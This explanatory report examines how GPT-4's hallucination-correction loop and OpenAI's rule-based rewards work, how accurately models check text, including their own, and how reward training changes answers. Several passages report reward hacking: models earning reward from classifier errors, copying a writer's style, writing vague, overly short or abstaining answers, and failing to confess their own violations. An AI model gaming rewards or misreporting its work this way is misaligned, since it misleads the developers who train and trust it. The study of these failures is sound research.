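In its work on refusals, OpenAI used GPT-4's judgments differently in training. GPT-4 classifiers, which OpenAI called rule-based reward models, provided an extra reward. They sorted each answer into a category such as "a refusal in the desired style" or "containing disallowed content".

Suppose that, in the council example, GPT-4 summarises a new notice during reinforcement learning and invents a cost. With a rule-based reward for hallucination, a classifier would compare the summary with the notice, find the invented cost and lower that summary's reward. With the loop, nobody checks that summary. Its reward depends on whether the reward model has learned from earlier pairs to score unsupported details lower, and on how it weighs them against everything it has learned to score higher.

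Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, explain why OpenAI prefers direct scoring for refusals. Turning rules into comparison data and then training a reward model on the data can lose some of the detail in the rules, and direct scoring skips that step. Their version adds a weighted sum to the usual score:

total reward = reward model's score + *w*₁*φ*₁ + *w*₂*φ*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*φ*ₙ

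Most of the *φ* terms are a language model's estimate of the probability that a simple statement about the answer is true, such as "it contains a short apology." The weights *w* come from a small set of comparisons. On a combined measure of safety and usefulness, this method scored 97.1, compared with 91.7 for training on human safety comparisons. The result covers only refusals, so it doesn't show that direct scoring would have worked better for hallucination. OpenAI's *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards* dates the company's use of such rewards to the GPT-4 launch.

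OpenAI hasn't explained why it did not do the same for hallucination. One possible reason is the extra computation, since a classifier would have to read the whole supplied text for every answer during reinforcement learning, whereas the loop does its checking once, beforehand. Accuracy may be another reason. Mu and colleagues found that language models classify more accurately when asked a narrow question, such as whether a text contains an apology, than when applying a long policy all at once. On answers they had labelled by hand, accuracy on these narrow questions ranged from 44% for the smallest model to 94% for the largest. "List all hallucinations" is much broader, because it requires checking every claim in the answer. Direct scoring would also let GPT-4 earn reward from the classifier's mistakes, although a flawed reward model has the same problem.

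OpenAI also reports that, for refusals, it rewrote some of the reward model's training data that conflicted with the rules, and set the weights to overcome the reward model's unwanted preferences. It reports no such precaution for hallucination. Human comparisons probably conflicted with the loop's pairs too, since a labeller who read the two council summaries might well have preferred the one with the fact about asbestos. If OpenAI left such comparisons unchanged, the reward model had to learn from contradictory examples.

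Researchers have since tried rewarding faithfulness during reinforcement learning itself. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) does this step by step for small reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. The models' reasoning strayed from the supplied text more than their final answers did, so a correct answer could follow from reasoning that the text didn't support, and the loop OpenAI published for GPT-4 checks only the answer.

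## How often the model's check of itself is wrong

In the loop for supplied texts, GPT-4 judged which answers contained hallucinations and which rewrites were free of them. OpenAI published no error rates for these judgments. Researchers have since measured how well language models, mostly newer ones, spot unsupported statements. The results range from almost perfect to missing four in five of them.

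### How a stored pair can mislead

A checker can miss a hallucination, or it can raise a false flag by listing a sound statement as a hallucination. GPT-4 also wrote the rewrites, which can be flawed too. The table uses the council notice to show four kinds of misleading pair. The first summary of the notice contained an invented cost of £40,000 and added a true fact about the UK's asbestos ban.

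| What goes wrong | Example | What the pair teaches | How it shows in a sample of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first check misses a hallucination | GPT-4 lists the £40,000 but not the ban, and the rewrite keeps the ban | Adding the ban costs nothing | Both answers contain the same unsupported statement |
| The first check raises a false flag | GPT-4 lists the six-week closure, and the rewrite drops it | Reporting the closure is a fault | The "worse" answer contains no hallucination |
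| The rewrite fabricates and the recheck misses it | The rewrite says that the council has not yet published the cost | The new fabrication is an improvement | The "better" answer contains an unsupported statement that the other lacks |
| The rewrite passes by deleting useful content | The rewrite says only that the council will vote on 9 May | Saying less is safer | The "better" answer is much shorter and omits facts from the notice |

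The stored pairs don't include every hallucination GPT-4 missed, because an answer that passes the first check produces no pair. Finding the rest requires reading those answers too.

### A calculation with invented rates

An example with invented rates shows how these errors add up. Suppose GPT-4 answers 1,000 prompts and 300 of the answers contain a hallucination. The checker flags 80% of the answers with hallucinations and 10% of the clean ones, in the first check and in every recheck. Each rewrite has a 70% chance of being clean, whatever came before it.

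In the first check, GPT-4 flags 240 of the 300 bad answers and misses 60. It also flags 70 of the 700 clean ones, so 310 answers go on to the rewriting step.

A rewrite can pass the recheck in two ways:

- It is clean and the checker leaves it alone: 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63.
- It still hallucinates and the checker misses this: 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06.

So 69% of rewrites pass in any round. After five rounds, 1 − 0.31⁵ = 99.7% of the 310 answers have a rewrite that passed, which gives about 309 pairs. The rewrite is actually free of hallucinations in 0.63 / 0.69 = 91% of those pairs.

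| | Rewrite is clean | Rewrite still hallucinates |
|---|---|---|
| Original hallucinates | 218 | 21 |
| Original is clean | 64 | 6 |

About 218 of the 309 pairs (71%) match OpenAI's description: a hallucinating answer next to a corrected one. In the 64 pairs where neither answer hallucinates, the rewrite has probably lost or blurred whatever sentence the checker wrongly flagged. In only six pairs (2%), the rewrite hallucinates and the original doesn't.

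The share of sound pairs depends heavily on how often the model hallucinates. If only 100 of the 1,000 answers had a hallucination, the same checker would flag 80 bad answers and 90 clean ones, and the share of sound pairs would fall from 71% to 43%. A developer who reran the loop on a model that hallucinates less would therefore get worse data, unless the checker improved too.

### Why extra rounds help less than they seem to

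The loop stops as soon as a rewrite passes, so a fifth round gives a bad rewrite another chance to pass. With the rates above, stopping after one round would give about 214 pairs, of which 151 (also 71%) would be sound. The later rounds add pairs without raising the share that are sound. The recheck does help, because without it 30% of the "better" answers would contain hallucinations instead of 9%.

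Even the 9% assumes that misses are random, so that a hallucination missed in one check still has an 80% chance of being caught in the next. Suppose 100 answers each contain an invented figure and a true outside fact, the checker always catches the figure, and rewrites remove everything the checker lists and add nothing new. If the checker misses outside facts at random 20% of the time, the fact gets past both the first check and the recheck in 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of cases, so about four of the 100 pairs keep it. If the checker never counts true statements as hallucinations, all 100 pairs keep it, because the rewrites pass the first recheck and the remaining rounds never run.

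Models sometimes repeat their mistakes when asked again. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, had two model families answer 100 trivia questions and then drew three more answers to each. One model made nine errors, and for four of them all three extra answers agreed with the mistake. The same happened with two of the other model's eight errors. The numbers are small and the questions came without a text to answer from, but the results suggest that asking again, however many times, would fail to expose a good part of a model's errors.

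Using different models helps, though less than one might expect. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found that the errors of ten language models used as judges had an average correlation of 0.21, and estimated that the ten provided about as much information as 3.5 independent judges. The standard formula for equally correlated measurements gives the same figure:

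effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) = 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5

With a correlation of 0.21, even an unlimited number of judges would count as fewer than five independent ones. Repeated checks by one model are probably much more correlated than that. If their correlation were 0.6, a hypothetical figure, five checks would count as about one and a half independent ones.

### Measured error rates

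*Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026) tested two recent models, GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on a task close to GPT-4's check of itself. The models read news articles of fewer than 400 words on average, each with a summary of about 50 or 60 words, and judged whether the summary contained anything the article didn't support. Across two datasets with 1,835 summaries in total, they matched the human labels 86–89% of the time.

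Some of the mismatches were the labellers' mistakes. Two of the researchers reviewed 141 cases in which the two models and the original label did not all agree. Where both models contradicted the label, the reviewers sided with the models 71% of the time on one dataset and 87% on the other. The reviewers could see the models' reasons while deciding, which may have swayed them. They also tended to call a summary hallucinated when in doubt.

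The review also showed that GPT-5 Mini tended to err by passing faulty summaries. In 19 of the reviewed cases, it passed a summary that both Gemini and the original labellers had faulted, and the reviewers agreed with GPT-5 Mini in only one. Gemini flagged far more summaries, and the reviewers upheld about three quarters of the verdicts that only Gemini gave.

Other checkers err towards false flags. *LEMON* (2026) extended RAGTruth, a collection of model answers in which people had marked hallucinations word by word, with answers from three more models, labelled by a language model. The labelling model's errors were overwhelmingly false flags, especially on question answering. In one case it listed a sentence about a magazine's apology as a hallucination, then wrote that the original text supported the sentence, "so it is not a hallucination." The program that read its output recorded a hallucination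 anyway. This affected only 1.7% of the flagged passages, but OpenAI's loop must also have needed a rule for deciding when GPT-4's list was empty, and a list like that one is easy to misread. In 2024, models that OpenAI had trained to criticise code also raised false flags, sometimes reporting bugs that didn't exist.

Error rates per sentence look lower than error rates per answer, because one false flag sends the whole answer for rewriting. *Averaging Bias* (2026) compared language models with a human annotator on 492 sentences from 100 summaries. Qwen3-32B, the most accurate model, disagreed with the annotator on 10–14% of sentences, depending on the dataset, and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B on up to 29%. These disagreements include misses and false flags, and some may be the annotator's own errors. If a checker wrongly flags 2% of sound sentences, a clean five-sentence answer has about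 a 10% chance of at least one false flag (1 − 0.98⁵), the rate used in the invented calculation. At 5% per sentence, the chance is 23%.

Checking claims against long sources is much harder. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *VeriTrail*, tested checkers on 734 claims from summaries of whole books, averaging 118,000 tokens each, and on 560 claims from answers based on 1,479 news articles. People had labelled whether the sources supported each claim. Some models read the source and gave a verdict, although GPT-4.1 Mini could fit only about 80% of the news articles. VeriTrail, the method the paper proposes, instead has a model (here GPT-4o) pick out the relevant sentences before it judges the claim. It starts from the summaries that the writing model produced along the way and works back to the original text. It can stop after one "not supported" verdict or wait for three in a row.

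| Checker | Books: unsupported claims caught | Books: supported claims wrongly flagged | News: unsupported claims caught | News: supported claims wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini, reading directly | 17.7% | 1.3% | 29.1% | 6.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, reading directly | 31.2% | 9.7% | 70.1% | 54.9% |
| VeriTrail, one negative verdict | 86.5% | 17.2% | 89.8% | 23.8% |
| VeriTrail, three in a row | 70.8% | 3.6% | 55.9% | 3.3% |

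Requiring three negative verdicts before flagging a claim removes most of the false flags but misses more hallucinations. When one negative verdict was enough, more than half of VeriTrail's flags for the books were wrong, although it wrongly flagged only 17% of the supported claims. The reported rates imply that only about one claim in seven was unsupported, so the false flags outnumbered the real hallucinations.

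If GPT-4 had checked as badly as GPT-4.1 Mini did on the books, the hypothetical calculation would give about 62 pairs instead of 309. The loop would miss 247 of the 300 hallucinating answers, and about a quarter of the "better" answers would still hallucinate. These figures are too pessimistic for GPT-4, which at launch could take in at most about 32,000 tokens at once and so must have worked with much shorter texts. But they suggest that OpenAI's pairs were less reliable for long documents than for short ones.

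*Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests GPT-4 as one of several automatic methods for detecting hallucinations in dialogue and in question answering based on a supplied text. On five sets of human-labelled answers, GPT-4 scored between 0.66 and 0.84 on weighted F1, a measure that reflects both misses and false flags, with 1 as a perfect score. It averaged 0.74, while random guessing would score 0.50 to 0.56. None of the other methods matched human judgment as consistently. Still, 0.74 is well short of what one would want from a checker that works without supervision, and the score doesn't show whether misses or false flags were more common.

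### When the checker wrote the text

In most of these tests, models checked text that other models had written, but GPT-4 checked its own. A model that misreads a text when it writes may misread it the same way when it checks. For example, the council notice says that the hall "would" close for six weeks, meaning that the closure depends on the vote. If GPT-4 took this as a firm plan and wrote that the hall "will" close, it could easily misread the notice again when checking and approve the sentence.

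*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) describes this effect in models that grade other models' answers. A grader marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have given the same answer, so it overrates models that are less accurate than itself, particularly those from the same company.

In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (2023), Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4 questions that it often answered wrongly, backing up its answers with further false claims. When they showed it those claims separately, it recognised 87% of its own mistakes. Each claim was easy to check on its own, for example that one number divides another.

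Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, is much less encouraging. In one test, Tsui put the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished answer and measured how often the model went on to reach the right result. The "blind spot" is the share of this ability that disappears when the error is the model's own:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with its own error) / (accuracy with the user's error)

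Across 14 open-source models that don't reason at length before answering, the average blind spot was 64.5%. A model with a blind spot of that size that recovers from 80% of errors in a user's message would recover from only about 28% of the same errors in its own answer. Adding the word "Wait" after the error removed most of the gap, so the models were often able to recover from errors that they otherwise didn't.

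OpenAI didn't specify how it showed GPT-4 its own answers in the loop. If an answer appeared as text to examine, its errors were easier for GPT-4 to catch. If it appeared as GPT-4's own previous turn in a conversation, Tsui's result suggests that GPT-4 would have missed more errors.

Attributing an error to someone else doesn't help a model that lacks the knowledge to spot it. Tsui also showed models their own naturally occurring errors in mathematics and factual questions, presented as somebody else's, and they caught only 4.3–10.8% of them. The main reason not to apply this figure to the loop is that those tasks had no supplied text to check against.

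A second review in the same conversation doesn't seem to help either. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 write 30 pieces of code, documentation and presentation scripts, planted five errors in each, and asked the model to find them. The model found 28% of the planted errors when it reviewed the text once in the original conversation. When it reviewed the text twice there, it found 23%, and a smaller share of its findings matched a planted error. In a fresh conversation that contained only the text, it found 27%, with fewer findings that matched no planted error.

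Song's fresh review had a clearly higher combined score than the repeated one, but its lead over a single review in the original conversation could be due to chance. The study is small, and Song withdrew some of its first claims after finding that one run's records could not be verified. The planted errors included missing content and instructions that wouldn't work in practice, which are harder to find than a statement absent from a notice.

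### The case for self-checking

Finding an error can be easier than avoiding it. When GPT-4 writes a summary, it has to choose what to include, word it and keep to the length, and it can't change a word it has already produced. When it checks the summary, it has the whole text in front of it and only one question to answer. This fits the snowballing result, in which GPT-4 could recognise false claims it had just made.

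Checking is easier still when the model is given a text to check against. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024), a survey of earlier experiments, concludes that self-correction works in tasks where reliable external feedback is available. Several studies found that models without such feedback could not correct or even detect their own mistakes. A supplied text plays a similar role to that feedback, although the model still has to compare its answer with the text.

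The best result came from a test that made the comparison very easy, reported in *The HalluRAG Dataset* (Ridder and Schilling, 2024). GPT-4o labelled sentences that smaller models had written in answer to questions about Wikipedia passages. It agreed with human labels on 97.8% of 274 sentences, and Ridder and Schilling thought the six disagreements were debatable. GPT-4o received the relevant passage and, where there was one, the exact words that answered the question. It also answered four yes-or-no questions about each sentence, such as whether the sentence conflicted with the passage, instead of making one broad judgment. Nothing in OpenAI's published instruction to "list all hallucinations" suggests similar help.

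The alternative to the model's check was human labelling, and InstructGPT's labellers often disagreed with each other. A reward model can learn from comparisons that contain some random mistakes, and with the invented rates, only 2% of the loop's pairs point the wrong way on hallucination. The checker's blind spots are more worrying because they don't cancel out. If GPT-4 never listed true outside facts as hallucinations, none of the thousands of pairs would train the reward model against them.

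OpenAI has since tried training a model to report its own faults. *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking that writes a confession after its answer. The confession lists the instructions the answer should have followed and assesses whether it followed them. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty, and nothing in the confession affects the reward for the answer, so the model isn't penalized for admitting a fault.

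In tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, including hallucination, the model broke its instructions without confessing in an average of 4.4% of cases. This seems to be a share of all cases, including those in which the model did nothing wrong. On that reading, the model would have failed to confess 22% of its violations if it broke its instructions in 20% of cases, and about 7% if it broke them in 60%.

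Almost all the missed confessions came from ambiguous instructions or from the model not realising that it had made a mistake. Training for honesty can't fix the second problem, which includes sincere hallucinations. GPT-4 had little reason to hide errors when listing them, so the method would probably have improved the loop less than a better way of comparing the answer with the text.

### Checks to run on the pairs

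A team that builds data this way can estimate how often most of these errors occur, with little effort, before training on it. Having people read a sample of the data is the most informative step.

They should read some of the stored pairs and some of the answers that GPT-4 passed at the first check. With the invented rates, a random sample of 200 pairs would show that about 71% are sound, give or take six percentage points. Of the 690 answers that passed the first check, 60 contain hallucinations, so a sample of 200 would include about 17 of them. Scaling those 17 up to all 690 answers gives about 59 missed hallucinations. The checker caught another 240, so it missed about 20% of the total. A sample of pairs could not reveal this miss rate.

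The readers should mark unsupported statements before they see GPT-4's list, because a confident explanation can persuade people, as may have happened in the review by Atasoy and colleagues. Two people should read each item, since their disagreements show where the definition of a hallucination needs work. In the Atasoy review, the two readers agreed on 83–88% of the disputed cases. For the council summary, the readers would have to agree in advance that a true statement about asbestos counts as a hallucination.

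A second checker, preferably from another company, can then cover far more pairs than people can. What it contributes depends on how the team combines the verdicts. If a second checker had the same invented rates as GPT-4 and made its errors independently:

| Rule for flagging an answer | Bad answers caught (of 300) | Clean answers flagged (of 700) | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
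| GPT-4 alone | 240 | 70 | 77% |
| Both checkers must flag it | 192 | 7 | 96% |
| Either checker may flag it | 288 | 133 | 68% |

For training pairs, requiring both checkers to flag an answer is probably the better rule, since a missed answer only loses a pair while a false flag creates a bad one. Real checkers share some errors, so the gains would be smaller than in the table. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to measure this overlap and choose the voting rule before applying it to new data. The human sample can serve as that set.

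A word count can catch rewrites that pass by deleting useful content, which neither step is designed to do. The original council summary has 35 words. GPT-4's list covers 12 of them, five about the cost and seven about the ban, and the final rewrite has 23 words, so it lost only what was listed. If the rewrite had also dropped the sentence about the closure, it would have 15 words, eight fewer than removing the listed words would leave. A program can calculate this difference for every pair of original and rewrite and send the pairs with the largest differences to a person, who can check the missing words against the source.

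## What a model learns from such comparisons

GPT-4 learned from the comparison pairs only through the reward model, so anything the reward model learns from the pairs can end up in GPT-4's answers. This includes patterns that have nothing to do with accuracy, even if every label is correct.

### The loss

A reward model learns by reducing its loss, a number that measures how badly its scores fit the labels. The usual loss for one pair, which Ouyang and colleagues used for InstructGPT, is:

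loss = −log σ(*r*(better) − *r*(worse))

- *r*(better) is the reward model's score for the answer that the label prefers.
- *r*(worse) is its score for the other answer to the same prompt.
- σ is the logistic function, σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)), which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Here that value is the predicted probability that a labeller prefers the better answer.
- log is the natural logarithm.

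Suppose the extra fact about asbestos at first leads the reward model to score the original summary of the council notice 0.8 and the corrected one 0.2. The corrected summary's score minus the original's is −0.6, σ(−0.6) is 0.35, and the loss is 1.04. Training on this pair raises the corrected summary's score and lowers the original's. If they reach 1.1 and −0.4, the difference is 1.5, σ(1.5) is 0.82, and the loss falls to 0.20.

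The size of the push on the scores is 1 − σ, which drops from 0.65 to 0.18 in this example, so pairs that the reward model already gets right have little effect on it. When a pair is labelled wrongly, the push grows as the reward model scores the pair more accurately.

OpenAI did not publish the loss for GPT-4's reward models, though it probably had this form because OpenAI based its method on InstructGPT's. It also did not publish what share of the training pairs concerned hallucination, which matters when pairs disagree. Suppose people preferred a summary with a useful outside fact in 300 comparisons, and the loop adds 100 pairs in which the stricter summary is marked as better. If the reward model cannot tell the two groups apart, the loss is lowest when it gives the stricter summary a 25% chance of being preferred, which means scoring it about 1.1 points lower. The summary with the outside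 fact would still get the higher reward. If the loop added 600 pairs instead, the stricter summary would score about 0.7 points higher.

A reward model that takes full account of the prompt could learn to penalize outside facts only where the prompt rules them out. But if labellers also rewarded such facts on those prompts, what the model learned would depend on how many comparisons favoured each side.

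### What else the pairs have in common

The loss uses only the two scores, and the label doesn't include the reason for the preference. In the council pair, the original has 35 words and two unsupported statements, and the corrected summary has 23 words and none. A reward model that deducts 0.75 points per unsupported statement would score the corrected summary 1.5 points higher. A model that ignores the notice and deducts 0.125 points per word would produce the same gap, and therefore the same loss of 0.20. But given two new faithful summaries of 45 and 20 words, the first model would score them equally, while the second would give the shorter one a 96% chance of winning.

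Since the loop mostly deletes things, its better answers probably also contain fewer names and figures, and more sentences such as "the notice does not give a cost". Among the flagged ChatGPT answers, "in the early 1930s" would rank above "1936" as the opening date of the Sydney Harbour Bridge. These features do go with accuracy, because every specific detail is a chance to be wrong. OpenAI's trainers tended to prefer longer answers, so the company's other comparisons may have partly offset the pull towards short ones.

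A preference for one writer's style can do more damage than a preference for brevity. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Memory Alignment*, trained Baichuan1-Chat, a Chinese chatbot, on pairs of right and wrong answers to short factual questions. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which applies the same loss to the chatbot itself, without a reward model. An answer's score is how much more probable the answer has become since training began, on a logarithmic scale. The results depended on who wrote the answers:

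| Source of the right answers | Source of the wrong answers | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|
| No training | No training | 48.2% |
| The chatbot | The chatbot | 58.3% |
| GPT-4 | GPT-4 | 49.1% |
| The chatbot, with a reference text | The chatbot, without it | 18.2% |
| GPT-4 | The chatbot | 5.4% |

The labels in the bottom two rows were generally correct, yet accuracy collapsed. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to reward hacking, in which the chatbot raised its score without answering correctly, here probably by copying one source's style. The two answers in each of the loop's pairs should differ little in style, because GPT-4 wrote both, though under different instructions, and the corrected answer usually repeats most of the original. The user flags carry more risk, because if OpenAI paired flagged answers from GPT-3.5 with new ones from GPT-4, the reward model could have learned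 partly to recognise GPT-4's writing.

*Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (He, Yen and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to make length useless as a clue to which answer is better. The researchers start with a list of claims and an answer that uses them, then delete some claims and have a model write a new answer from the shorter list. The original answer is better when the model is given the full list, but the new one is better when it is given the shorter list, because the original then contains claims that the list doesn't support. In the same way, the council summary with the £40,000 cost would become the better answer if the notice gave that cost. OpenAI's published loop does not include pairs of this kind.

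### How reinforcement learning amplifies a preference

Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely, and the main brake on it is the penalty for drifting away from the starting model. If *β* is the strength of this penalty and training runs until nothing more can be gained:

new odds = old odds × e^(score gap / *β*)

Suppose a model gives a detailed answer nine times in ten and a terse one otherwise, and the reward model scores the terse one 0.5 points higher. With *β* = 0.5, terse answers rise from 10% to 23%. With *β* = 0.1, they rise to 94%. In practice training stops before reaching these percentages, but it moves in the same direction, so a small difference in reward can make a rare kind of answer the usual one.

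Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, saw this happen when they rewarded answers for containing no errors. With *β* at 0.001, their model learned to write very short, uninformative answers, which had fewer errors but did worse on a test of general helpfulness. Raising *β* to 0.003 prevented this. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Refuse to Richness*, saw answers shrink sharply within a few training steps when the reward depended only on avoiding unsupported sentences, and had to add a penalty for answers too short to judge.

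### Rewarding truth and abstention

OpenAI published no comparison of GPT-4 trained with and without the hallucination pairs. The closest public experiments used much smaller models, and most of them used a checker's verdict directly as the reward instead of training a reward model on pairs.

*TruthRL* trained Llama 3.1 8B, a model from Meta, and Qwen2.5 7B, from Alibaba, on one set of factual questions and tested them on that set and three others. A right answer earned 1 point, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −1, so answering paid only when the chance of being right was above 50%. A control version gave −1 for abstentions too, so guessing always paid. The averages for Llama, without any documents to consult, were:

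| Training | Wrong | Right | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.1% | 32.1% | 14.8% |
| Imitating correct answers | 75.2% | 24.8% | 0% |
| Ordinary RLHF | 57.8% | 20.7% | 21.5% |
| RLKF | 34.7% | 24.9% | 40.4% |
| Control reward | 63.3% | 36.7% | 0% |
| TruthRL | 20.5% | 31.0% | 48.5% |

TruthRL removed more than half of the wrong answers and lowered accuracy by about one point. RLKF is closer to GPT-4's training, because it trains a reward model to favour refusals when a question is beyond the language model's knowledge. It cut wrong answers by about a third, but right answers also fell by more than a fifth. For Qwen, TruthRL cut wrong answers from 61.4% to 12.9%, and right answers fell from 22.7% to 18.6%.

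Raising the reward for abstaining reduces wrong answers, but it also reduces right ones. On the questions Llama had trained on, this time with documents to consult, raising the reward from −0.5 to 0.5 cut wrong answers from 26.9% to 15.8% and right answers from about 58% to 51%, while abstentions rose from 15.4% to 33.7%. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports the same trade-off, and that moderate rewards for "I don't know" cut errors without severe losses in accuracy, particularly in larger models.

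Studies disagree on how well this caution transfers to new subjects. TruthRL's Llama model kept its gains on question sets it had not trained on, and improved slightly on school maths problems. But when *KARL* (2026) tested a three-level reward of this type on biomedical questions outside the training material, accuracy fell by 16.8% for a Llama 3.1 model and 18.0% for a Qwen2.5 one. *KARL* also describes an "abstention trap". Early in training, most attempts at hard questions fail, so abstaining earns the most reward, and the model may get stuck abstaining before it has learned to answer.

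Chen and colleagues used ordinary chat prompts as well as factual questions, so their study is more informative about side effects. They took prompts from real conversations and collected web pages relevant to each one. A second model compared each new answer with passages from these pages. The answer earned 1 point if the passages contradicted nothing in it, and 0 otherwise. Abstaining also earned 1 point, so only the drift penalty kept the model from abstaining every time.

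They compared this binary reward with several alternatives, all applied to Alibaba's Qwen3-8B:

| Training | False claims in long answers | Wrong short answers | Helpfulness (AlpacaEval) | Average of ten skill tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7 | 61.6 |
| Imitating the most accurate answers | 60.9% | 60.2% | 55.7 | 61.2 |
| DPO on more and less accurate answers | 53.4% | 57.2% | 53.0 | 61.2 |
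| RL, general quality score | 65.4% | 58.4% | 55.0 | 60.6 |
| RL, share of supported claims | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2 | 59.6 |
| RL, binary reward | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9 | 62.2 |

The general quality score came from a language model that rated whole answers from 0 to 10, and training on it made long answers less accurate. In one example, correcting a factual error raised the rating by only 0.1. Human rankings of whole answers could easily give factual errors too little weight as well, which is a reason to add pairs that are specifically about errors.

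Rewarding the share of supported claims reduced hallucination but hurt helpfulness. The model learned to write vague, trivially true sentences and to add irrelevant facts, both of which raise the share. Under the binary reward, a response with a single false claim gets no reward, no matter how many true claims it adds.

In biographies, the binary reward cut the average number of claims from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct claims only fell from 8.8 to 8.6. On short questions about lesser-known subjects, the model abstained 55% of the time, and its accuracy on the questions it did answer rose from 22% to 40%. Chen and colleagues had planned to stop training if the score on any skill test fell by more than 10%, so the small loss in skills partly reflects that rule.

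DPO on pairs reduced hallucination much less than reinforcement learning did. The two answers in each pair differed in length by less than 10%, so the model couldn't just learn to write less. Chen and colleagues attribute the weaker result to collecting the pairs only once, from the untrained model, and to errors in even the preferred answers. OpenAI's preferred answers probably contained errors too, but its reward model could score new answers throughout GPT-4's training, so the DPO row may understate what such pairs can achieve.

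### What gets lost

In biographies, the number of correct claims did not fall much because most of the claims the model removed were false. When the model works from a supplied text, most of its claims are correct to begin with, so removing claims is more likely to reduce the number of correct ones.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, trained two small models on supplied texts and open questions. On a test with supplied documents, the share of answers with no unsupported claims rose from 35% to 79% for Xiaomi's MiMo-7B and from 47% to 79% for Qwen3-4B. The number of claims per answer also fell, from 14.2 to 5.4 for MiMo and from 8.5 to 4.2 for Qwen.

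Multiplying the number of claims per answer by the share that were accurate gives the number of supported claims. This fell from about 12.1 to 5.1 for MiMo after training, and from 7.1 to 3.9 for Qwen. MiMo's answers lost about seven supported claims each, but fewer than two unsupported ones.

Attempts to prevent this didn't work well. When the researchers rewarded answers for containing as many claims as the untrained model's, the answers got longer but less accurate. They then rewarded answers that a judge found more informative than the untrained model's, but the judge kept preferring the shorter, more accurate answers, so length hardly changed.

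A shorter answer isn't necessarily a worse one, so the same research group later measured what the answers left out. For *From Refuse to Richness*, they had language models write a checklist of the points that a good answer to each question should cover. They then trained Qwen3-4B and a Llama-based model with several rewards. On supplied documents, a reward for avoiding unsupported sentences had these effects on Qwen:

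- fully supported answers rose from 44% to 81%
- coverage of the checklist fell from 60% to 43%
- claims per answer fell by about half, from 9.5 to 4.6

Adding the checklist to the reward, along with a small bonus for beating the untrained model's answer, raised coverage to 75%, but only 58% of answers were fully supported. Rewarding coverage alone produced the richest answers and the most hallucination.

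Training also had side effects on tasks that have little to do with facts. In creative writing, Qwen's answers beat those of a fixed rival model 21% of the time before training and 11% after training on the reward for support alone. With the combined reward, the figure rose to 29%. A model that learns to avoid unsupported statements everywhere will be bad at tasks that require invention, such as writing an email to Socrates. GPT-4's other human comparisons should have limited this harm, because they covered many tasks in which invention is welcome.

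It also isn't clear that the models learned to recognise the limits of their knowledge. In the 2025 experiments, Wang and colleagues gave 1 point for a right answer, 0.1 for "I don't know" and 0 for a wrong answer. Wrong answers became rarer within the first 40 training steps, long before accuracy improved much, so caution is easier to teach than knowledge. But they trained another version in which only half of the prompts told the model it could say "I don't know". When they removed that instruction from the test prompts, this model never declined an unanswerable question. They recommend putting the instruction in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a chatbot.

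None of this training taught the model a middle option between answering and refusing. Wang and colleagues suggest that a future reward could encourage a firm tone when the model is confident and a tentative one when it is less confident. Schulman had proposed much the same in April 2023.

### Earlier experiments

Researchers outside OpenAI started to automatically build preference pairs for accuracy in the year GPT-4 came out. Tian and colleagues (2023) had a model write several answers to the same prompt, then ranked them either by how many of their claims Wikipedia supported or by the model's own confidence. They trained the model on the pairs with DPO. The trained model made 58% fewer factual errors in biographies and 40% fewer in answers to medical questions than the chat version of Llama 2 7B.

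Zhang and colleagues later reran the Wikipedia-based method on two other models to see whether the gains carried over to different tasks. Accuracy on short factual questions barely changed for Qwen2-7B (56.3% before, 56.2% after) and rose by two points for Baichuan1. Scores on a broad test of skills such as writing and reasoning fell from 6.69 to 6.49 out of 10 for Qwen2 and from 5.03 to 4.29 for Baichuan1. FLAME, which also trains models to follow instructions, slightly lowered Qwen2's accuracy on the short questions but made its answers more helpful.

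Their own method uses short questions with known answers. For each question, they sampled eight answers from the model itself and paired right ones with wrong ones. This raised Qwen2's accuracy to 58.8% and its skills score to 6.96. Short questions probably give a clearer signal about accuracy, because a biography with 30 claims can win a comparison for other reasons. OpenAI's flagged answers came from ordinary chats, so they were probably more like the biographies.

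Roit and colleagues (2023) used reinforcement learning to make summaries more faithful to the supplied article. The reward came from a model that judges whether one text follows from another, in this case whether the summary follows from the article. The summaries became more faithful, more concise and better at picking out the important points, according to both automatic measures and human raters. So shortening can help when the original summaries are padded.

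Developers can also look for the limits of a model's knowledge before fine-tuning it. Meta described a way to do this for Llama 3 in 2024. Llama 3 wrote questions about passages from its own pre-training text, answered each one several times, and checked the answers against the passage. Meta then trained it to refuse questions to which its answers were consistently informative but wrong.

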